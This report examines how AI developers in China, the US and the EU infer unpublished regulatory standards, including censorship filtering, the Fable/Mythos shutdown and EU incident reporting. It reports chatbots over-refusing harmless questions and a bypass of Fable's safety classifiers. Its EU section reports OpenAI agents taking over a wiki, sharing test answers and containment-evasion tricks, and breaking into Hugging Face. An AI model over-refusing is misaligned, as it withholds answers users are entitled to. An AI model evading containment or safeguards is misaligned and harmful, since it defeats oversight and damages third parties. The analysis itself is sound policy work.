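A simple model illustrates how much a developer can learn from being refused. In the model, a chatbot's openness on sensitive subjects runs from 0, where it answers nothing, to 1, where it answers everything. Officials have a limit on this scale, and the developer thinks it is equally likely to be at any point.

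The developer first submits a chatbot with an openness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is above 0.5 if the chatbot passes and below 0.5 if officials refuse it. Either result halves the range where the limit could be, and the developer next submits a chatbot at the midpoint of what remains. After five rounds, the range is 1/32 of its original width, or about 0.03.

This works only if the answers are reliable. Two officials may judge the same reply differently, and chance affects any test based on a sample. For example, a model that would refuse 4% of all ordinary questions is within the 5% limit but would exceed it in about one in seven random samples of 300.

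Information theory measures how much such errors cost. A reliable yes or no carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. If a fraction e of the answers are wrong, each carries only 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

For an error rate of 20%, H is about 0.72, which leaves 0.28 bits per answer. Narrowing the range to 1/32 takes five bits, so the developer needs at least about 18 rounds on average (5 / 0.28) instead of five, even with the best plan for choosing what to submit.

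A developer that trusted each answer would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting five correct answers in a row, and a single wrong one would send the search into a range that doesn't contain the limit. If it submitted every version five times and went with the majority answer, it would need 25 rounds and still have a 26% chance of ending up in the wrong range.

At one round a month, 18 rounds would take a year and a half, and the limit might change in that time. Bit Wise's lawyers said that what happened to a company three months earlier might differ from what would happen now.

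Developers would learn considerably faster if officials gave reasons. If officials either passed a model or named the one risk out of 31 on which it failed, the 32 possible replies could carry up to five bits, as much as five reliable pass-or-fail answers. A developer whose model failed would then know what to fix, but not how far to go.

Companies can also pool what they learn. Three developers facing the same limit could submit chatbots at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and learn in one round what a single company would learn in two. An agency with 31 clients could in principle narrow the limit to a range of 1/32 after one round. Real clients are unlikely to volunteer for submissions that are bound to fail, but an agency that has seen many refusals still knows far more than a newcomer. This knowledge is less useful if provinces apply different limits.

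### Why developers restrict more than the authority wants

Halving the range is a good way to find the limit, but it is risky for a company that is filing to launch a product. If the company started in the middle, it would fail its first review half the time, and a failure can delay the launch by months in a fast-moving market.

Let v be the value of a fully open chatbot, and assume that a chatbot with openness q is worth vq. A refusal costs c. If reviewers make no mistakes, a submission at q passes with probability 1 − q, so the expected gain is

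(1 − q)vq − qc,

which is highest at q = (1 − c/v)/2. A company that loses nothing from a refusal submits at 0.5. If a refusal costs half of v, it submits at 0.25, and if a refusal costs as much as v or more, it submits a chatbot that answers nothing sensitive. The formula treats the submission as a single gamble. The chance to try again makes refusals less costly, but the company still has a reason to start low.

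After passing at 0.25, the developer knows only that the limit is between 0.25 and 1. On average, officials would have accepted 0.625, which is two and a half times as much openness. The developer has little reason to look for the actual limit, because it would have to risk another refusal. Rivals that copy its chatbot also copy the unnecessary restrictions.

Officials seem to have anticipated this, since the 5% limit on refusing ordinary questions counteracts it. TC260-003 requires the bank of questions that a model should answer to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't make its model avoid everything about China. But the bank needs only 20 questions on each subject. If it contains 500 in all, a model could refuse all 20 questions about the political system, answer the rest, and have a refusal rate of 4%.

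The limit also matters less once the review is over. A developer at a Shanghai internet company told McMorrow and Hu that models have to respond during the CAC's tests, but that "once they go live, no one is watching". Some companies had therefore banned all topics related to Xi. Officials do watch for illegal content. The first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. A campaign of that kind is unlikely to penalize a chatbot for declining harmless questions.

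Training alone does not reliably produce the answers officials want, which makes the problem worse. When a laboratory at Fudan University put difficult political questions to several models, ByteDance's scored highest, with a "safety compliance rate" of only 66.4%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers therefore also filter their models' answers. Huan Li, who was building a chatbot, told McMorrow and Hu that companies typically use a classifier, similar to an email spam filter, that replaces an answer when it falls into a sensitive category. Developers can quickly tighten such a filter after a failed review, but it can't easily distinguish a dangerous answer from a careful one on the same subject.

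Financial Times reporters asked a chatbot made by the start-up 01.AI about human rights in China and Xi's leadership. It gave a nuanced answer that mentioned what critics say, but an apology soon replaced the answer. Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot, rejected most questions about Xi.

Tests from 2024 in ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* help to distinguish restrictions imposed by a filter from those built into the model. Alibaba's Qianwen and another Chinese model, Baichuan, gave different answers on their Chinese platforms than on Hugging Face, an American site where people can download and try models. This suggests some of the restrictions were specific to the domestic service, where the CAC's requirements apply. DeepSeek's answers followed the party line in both places, so its developer had probably built the restrictions into the model.

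A review by CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, notes that later research has also found refusals and political bias in Chinese models. But models from companies that don't have to file with the CAC also refuse some prompts. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, gave identical political prompts about ten countries to ten models, all American except for one or more from DeepSeek.

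Fortune (2026) reported that the American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere, based on tests that researchers ran from Australia.

It is harder to show that Chinese chatbots refuse more than the CAC wants, because nobody outside the agency knows exactly what it wants refused. The best evidence is the Shanghai developer's account, together with the 5% limit, which officials would have had little reason to set if companies never refused too much. Researchers could test the account by asking a chatbot the same ordinary questions during its review and again a few months after launch. If developers tighten their filters after the review, the refusal rate should rise.

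## United States review of frontier models under unpublished criteria

American officials also examine AI models before launch, but they have published less about their tests than China's regulator, whose published criteria include the scores developers' own tests should reach. An American developer with a very capable model has to rely on a short executive order, whatever officials have told it privately, and the example of Anthropic, whose two most powerful models went offline for 19 days in June 2026.

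### The concern over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what it might do to the financial sector. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to him and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

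The White House also made a request to Anthropic about the model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that officials had no specific authority to block a model's deployment and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its already poor relationship with the White House.

Officials meanwhile worked on a more regular process. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* recounts that President Trump first delayed an order that would have created a voluntary reporting system for advanced models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409. By then, Anthropic had spent several weeks discussing the approach with White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security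 agencies, so it probably knew much more about what officials wanted than anyone could learn from the order's text.

### What the order left open

The NSA director's classified test for covered models measures their "advanced cyber capabilities". The Federal Register text lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model scored.

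A covered model is one that officials would like to examine. The order sets no standard for passing and doesn't provide for a decision to approve or refuse the model. A developer could therefore know that its model is covered without knowing what officials would do if they disliked the results.

The 30-day period ends when the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", which usually happens before a public launch. If a company gives the government the full 30 days and then has its partners test the model for four weeks, the public launch comes 58 days after officials get access. Under the order, developers can work with the government to choose those partners.

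The order doesn't name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It required the agencies designing the process to consult the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. But the officials whom the NSA director must consult about the threshold come from the White House, the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency, so CAISI had no guaranteed say in which models the government would want to test.

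Most developers first learned from their lawyers what the order might mean for them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the voluntary system could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Both could draw on precedent, since companies had often treated other agencies' optional guidance as compulsory, and events proved the firms right ten days later.

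### The day Fable went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests that look like hacking. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those that tested the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

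*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned date several times and met no objection. The company seems to have taken this silence as enough. A no-action letter would have recorded which facts the staff had considered and what they had concluded. Without that record, officials were free to object as soon as they heard something new.

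According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had already threatened the company with export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Other reports identified the organisation as SK Telecom, a large South Korean phone company.

The new information came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June, apparently because officials had asked Amazon for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

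Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. Officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar account in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not say what the threat was.

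Both accounts may be accurate. A company that hadn't seen the evidence could easily have heard an unexplained ultimatum from officials who believed they were begging for cooperation. The officials also complained that they couldn't reach Amodei at first. A person close to the company replied that he was on the phone within 75 minutes of their first request, made around noon, which would have left him about four hours to change their minds.

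At 5.21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the request into an order. In a letter, he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but he didn't explain why these models needed restricting, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

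Americans were still formally allowed to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone that night. The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

The letter applied to one company, but others immediately drew conclusions from it. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios. An administration official gave the same reporters the closest thing yet to a public criterion. The official said that other developers' existing models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, but that any model at or above its level would have to go through the administration. Developers thus learned the new system's most important rule from an unnamed official in a news story, and nobody had publicly defined the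 level it referred to.

### The security case

The administration has never fully explained its reasons in public, but its officials have made a serious argument in letters and interviews. Anthropic accepts the argument's starting point. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

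If users could bypass the safeguards, anyone with an account might gain a first-rate hacking tool. Officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof" that this was possible. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the bypass simple and easy to reproduce with other models, but officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous abilities. They acted less than two days after hearing of the problem, when the model was already available to hundreds of millions of people.

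Their other concern was who had access. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, the dispute over SK Telecom began before Fable launched, and Amazon's findings seem to have added to it. A foreign intelligence service that copied Mythos's abilities could use them for months before anyone noticed.

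Officials also thought Anthropic wasn't taking them seriously. One source said the episode would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

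Finally, officials wanted time to protect the government's own systems before such models spread. This is a good reason for a short delay, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. But it makes the standard even harder for a developer to guess, because whether a model is safe to release would depend partly on how well the government had patched its computers, which a developer can't learn by testing the model.

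Anthropic had a strong reply on the bypass, which had led Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise on weaker models, several could identify the same flaws. All eight it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had simply asked the questions that defenders ask. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

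Officials could answer that a few harmless examples don't show the worst a bypass can do. Anthropic said this bypass was narrow and gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos, but the government has published neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment of it. On the public evidence, the bypass was a weak reason for withdrawing a product that so many people used.

The worry about foreign access is more convincing, at least for Mythos, which lacked Fable's safeguards, but the order suited neither problem well. On paper, it did not stop an American criminal from using the bypass, and it barred a British engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco from using the company's own model. It worked against the bypass only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

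### The terms of return

Anthropic complied with the letter but publicly objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have some weakness. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law.

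Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. It wasn't obvious who would decide whether a fix was good enough. Lutnick's department had issued the order and ran the technical discussions, although Executive Order 14409 gave it only a consulting role. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was also holding technical meetings. He thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes far more agencies taking part than a single technical problem would normally need. A developer in this position has to learn what each office wants and which offices can overrule the others.

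Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex. He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. His department had looked at "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up in the wrong hands, and he was satisfied with the safeguards. The letter didn't mention Fable. The more dangerous of the two models came back first, to approved users. This fits the theory that officials cared at least as much about who had access as about what the model could do.

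The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and users got both models back the next day, although Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these loosely worded commitments.

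Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, Anthropic made its model less useful mainly to satisfy the government. Chinese developers do something similar when they tighten a filter after a failed review, though the subjects they block are political.

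Other developers could learn much from Anthropic's account because it was one of the few detailed public documents about the process. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would assign staff to help government testers and reserve computing power for them. It would also tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards and send them its reports on malicious use before publication.

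A rival reading that list would reasonably conclude that officials now expected advance notice and early access, even though the order called both voluntary. It wouldn't learn how long the access had to last or which promises had persuaded the government. Even Anthropic may not know which ones did, because it had offered them all at once.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale measures how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks that ability covers, how much work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first two. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government argued about whether there was a problem at all. If officials had accepted such a scale in May, the two sides could have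 argued about a score instead.

### OpenAI's turn

Before launching its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' abilities without waiting for a letter. It had intended to open the models to everyone that day, but officials asked it to begin with a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the models generally available as fast as it could.

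About 20 organisations approved by the White House got access, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The list wasn't public, and organisations could not apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not believe such government control of access should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

The request was not legally binding, and officials are not known to have threatened OpenAI. Fable was still offline when OpenAI announced its limited preview, so a threat was hardly necessary. The limited preview lasted about 12 days before clearance, and Anthropic's models were down for 19. If a day of shutdown harms a developer as much as a day of delay, the decision rule from earlier in the report favors delay only when refusal carries more than a 63% chance of a shutdown (12/19). But a shutdown also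 breaks products that customers have already built on the model. If each day of shutdown does five times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold falls to about 13% (12/95).

OpenAI couldn't have known either number of days in advance, and it may have agreed partly for goodwill or because it shared the government's concern. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best product, so it would probably have put the chance well above 13%.

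### A framework for invited readers

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, 60 days after the order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said it was "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was supposed to explain how a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and what confidentiality and security the government must provide when it gets access.

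On 4 August, several large technology companies went to the White House to review the evaluation framework. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) still described it as a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so developers who weren't at the meeting, including smaller ones, had to learn about it from attendees or the press.

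The framework's content resembles the guidance that agencies publish so that companies can plan around it, but the framework was distributed like private advice. Companies that had read it could prepare for a review, but they couldn't quote it in public if officials later departed from it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days, but set no date, according to a sworn statement filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release their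 products, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public.

The suit quickly led the government to release documents, 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the evaluation framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request to the framework itself, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the process, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws. Semafor reported the same month that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also urged the White House to publish the framework's text.

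On 30 October, ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite the agreement in September. The government did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding, and the index is the best public evidence of how the process works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

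| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

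The government took the names of the cleared partners in the messages from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD, so officials were going through developers' customers and telling the developers which ones could have a model early. The first message dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and Lutnick's letter on Mythos, and more than five weeks before the framework was complete. Over the 12 weeks the messages covered, officials sent one every three days on average.

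Some of ONCD's reasons are stronger than others. A developer might well lose business if rivals could read its customer list, and a document explaining the NSA's threshold could help a foreign government see which abilities the agency fears. It is harder to believe that publishing any sentence of a seven-page framework, which officials had gone through with several companies, would cause "grave damage to national security". A foreign spy would learn very little from the terms for protecting a developer's trade secrets, for example. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons as of 6 November.

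The refusal also left the legal basis unclear. ONCD cited a May draft of the order for the government's authority to run the process, but withheld the draft as legal advice. The draft would have been useful to a company that wanted to know whether it could safely say no.

### What other governments may see

Before Fable's launch, Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute test its safeguards alongside American officials. It is unclear whether a developer can still do this on its own schedule. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody outside the process can answer that without seeing the framework's text.

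The order gives the American government 30 days of access before the developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners". If a foreign testing institute counts as such a partner, the American government gets the model first and also helps decide whether the institute gets it at all. If the institute doesn't count, the order doesn't address its access, and a developer would have to ask. After the trouble over SK Telecom, few developers would give a covered model to a foreign body without asking the government first.

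British testers can find weaknesses that American ones miss, so a long wait could leave a flaw undiscovered until closer to the launch. CAISI can partly make up for this. It tested Fable's safeguards for the government, and developers reported their progress on encryption to both CAISI and the NSA. But outsiders know CAISI's opinion of Fable only because Anthropic published it, which is a poor substitute for hearing it from the testers.

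### The request to stop research

The disputes of June and July were about releasing models, but officials reportedly also tried to influence what developers study. The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

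Officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reported. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Pausing publication alone wouldn't address the risk of theft, which helps explain why the government might have asked for a pause in the work itself. But a pause at two American companies doesn't slow anyone else working on the same mathematics, and it delays the discovery of weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

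On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised cooperation between the companies and the government.

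The NSA's denial, which Barrett reported, came three days later. A developer that wanted to know what the agency expected of cryptography research had only a reported request, a denial, and a statement by two rivals that was compatible with either. OpenAI and Anthropic know what officials told them, but a company that wasn't on those calls would have to guess whether the same request applied to it.

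VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He gave no names or dates, and it isn't clear whether "several" includes Fable and Mythos. If officials have rejected models that the public never heard of, their control extends further than the published episodes show. VandeHei approved of the approach, calling it smart and proactive.

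### Whether this is licensing

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who helped propose regulating AI developers as organisations, argued when Trump signed the order that it in effect created an involuntary licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Ball was about to join OpenAI, as SmarterX noted, so he had some interest in the matter, but he had made the argument before the system affected OpenAI's own model.

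Adam Conner, from the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The executive sets the standard a model must meet, and decides who gets early access and when the public can have it. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the lack of any law, published rule or way to challenge decisions in court, which would let a president secretly favour one company or political party over another.

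He also calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the order, which rules out a mandatory licensing requirement. That claim is too strong for the order's text. The relevant sentence says only that nothing "in this section" authorises such a requirement, and a later clause leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched. Lutnick used export-control powers that existed before the order. His letter did contradict the impression any ordinary reader would have taken from the order ten days earlier, that a developer could launch a model without the government's permission.

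The events support the licensing argument less evenly than either critic suggests, because officials used several very different kinds of pressure:

| 2026 | What officials did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Made a request to Anthropic about Mythos | None |
| About the start of June | Threatened Anthropic with export controls | A threat, with a real power behind it |
| 12 June, afternoon | Told Anthropic to withdraw both models in 90 minutes, by its account | None known |
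| 12 June, evening | Required a licence for all foreign access | Binding, with penalties |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls in return for commitments | Controls could return |
| Autumn | Reportedly asked developers to pause cryptography research | None, and the NSA disputes the report |

Only the letter of 12 June forced a company to do anything, and no other letter of this kind is publicly known. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking any known law. Anthropic had launched Fable without permission three days before the letter, and officials did not penalise it for failing to ask. They acted because of what they had since heard about the model, which makes the letter closer to a product recall than to a licensing decision.

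After 12 June, though, a developer with a model at the level of Mythos had good reason to treat approval as necessary, because an official had said that such models must go through the administration. OpenAI did so within two weeks, and the press reported its clearance as ordinary news. Since June, the process has had most of the effects of a licence for the few companies that can build these models. There is much less evidence that it constrains developers of clearly weaker models, which the same official said were not a concern.

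In some ways a real licence would be easier on companies. A drug maker seeking FDA approval knows which studies to submit, and if the agency refuses, the company receives a decision it can challenge. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) draws on this comparison, asking readers to imagine a large drug industry in a country that has no FDA and is proud of it, until one developer comes forward with a warning. OpenAI's partners had no formal application to complete. If VandeHei is right about the rejected models, their developers were in effect refused a licence, probably without a document they could take to a judge.

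## The European Union's voluntary code and private dialogue with developers

Developers can read most of what the European Union expects of them in public documents, but the more detailed documents are less binding. The AI Act binds companies in every member state, but in broad terms. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For the few models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the large-scale harms these duties address, including biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

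The Commission has also published guidelines on how it interprets the Act's key terms, but a court could interpret the Act differently. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, which companies may choose to sign. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counted 40 measures in it, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

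The rest takes place in private, as developers email the AI Office, meet its staff and send it documents. Developers get much of their understanding of the published texts from these exchanges, and outsiders see little of them.

### What signing gives a developer

Every provider has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code, but signatories can prove compliance more easily. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they can rely on the code as evidence, and the AI Office will focus on whether they follow it. A company can sign or withdraw at any time.

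| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they satisfy the Act |
| Focus of enforcement | Adherence to the code | Whether the other measures are adequate |
| Requests for information and model access | The normal number | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Measures still incomplete soon after signing | The AI Office assumes good faith | No such promise |

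Signing the code gives a developer less protection than a no-action letter would, because the Commission has told signatories only what it will examine and that it will trust them more. It can still decide that a signatory has broken the Act.

Meta has not signed the code. No Chinese developer had signed it by February, when the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter and has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright another way. Some names on an earlier Commission list, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, have since disappeared, but none of them belongs to a leading developer.

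The Commission suggests that a company that rejects the code, as Meta did, carry out a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. If the company already does what 30 of the 40 measures require and has substitutes for the other ten, it would have to persuade officials that each substitute works. It will probably still have to go through the code measure by measure, but it can use a better or cheaper method where it has one.

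The maximum fine is proportionally higher for small companies. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of a year's sales. Such a company has more reason than Meta to want the simplest way of proving that it complies.

### One duty, from the statute to the incident report

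Under Article 55, a provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act gives no number of days. The safety and security chapter of the code does, counting from when the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
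| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, whether to people's health or fundamental rights, to the environment or to property | 15 days |

The signatory describes the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. While the case remains unresolved, the signatory provides an update at least every four weeks.

A case from 2026 shows how much judgement these deadlines require. In the spring, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tricks for getting around their containment, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Researchers made this public on 4 September. Three days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report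 from OpenAI.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the reporting duty therefore probably doesn't cover OpenAI's better-known incident of the summer, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the real world.

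The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which supports Uuk's reading. But the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to take over a wiki. Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since people outside the company suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale, but a court might still follow the definition.

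If the duty did apply, OpenAI had to decide what kind of incident this was. Hacking Hugging Face looks like a cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. Posting on a wiki that anyone may edit is harder to classify. It might count as serious harm to property, which has a 15-day deadline, or it might not be serious enough to report.

The starting date is also open to argument, because a company may notice odd behaviour long before it understands it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

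Finally, officials have to judge whether the response was good enough. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Other developers can learn from this remark that vague promises are not enough, but they would learn much more from a redacted copy of a report that the AI Office had accepted.

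### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the Signatory Taskforce around the beginning of February 2026 and chairs it. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that membership is open to companies that have signed the code and that most have joined. The taskforce discusses how to apply the code and looks at new technical evidence. It can also hear from outside groups, and members receive updates on what the regulator expects.

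The taskforce may comment on draft guidance, but its comments are advisory and don't replace the AI Office's formal public consultations. Members may still hear about an idea earlier than everyone else and can object before officials become attached to it.

The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and had held four by 17 July. It publishes the rules of procedure and the list of members, registers the meetings, and issues short summaries that leave out commercial secrets.

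At the July meeting, the members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in developers' safety frameworks. These clauses let a developer change its approach if a competitor releases a model that may be unsafe. The AI Office told members that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

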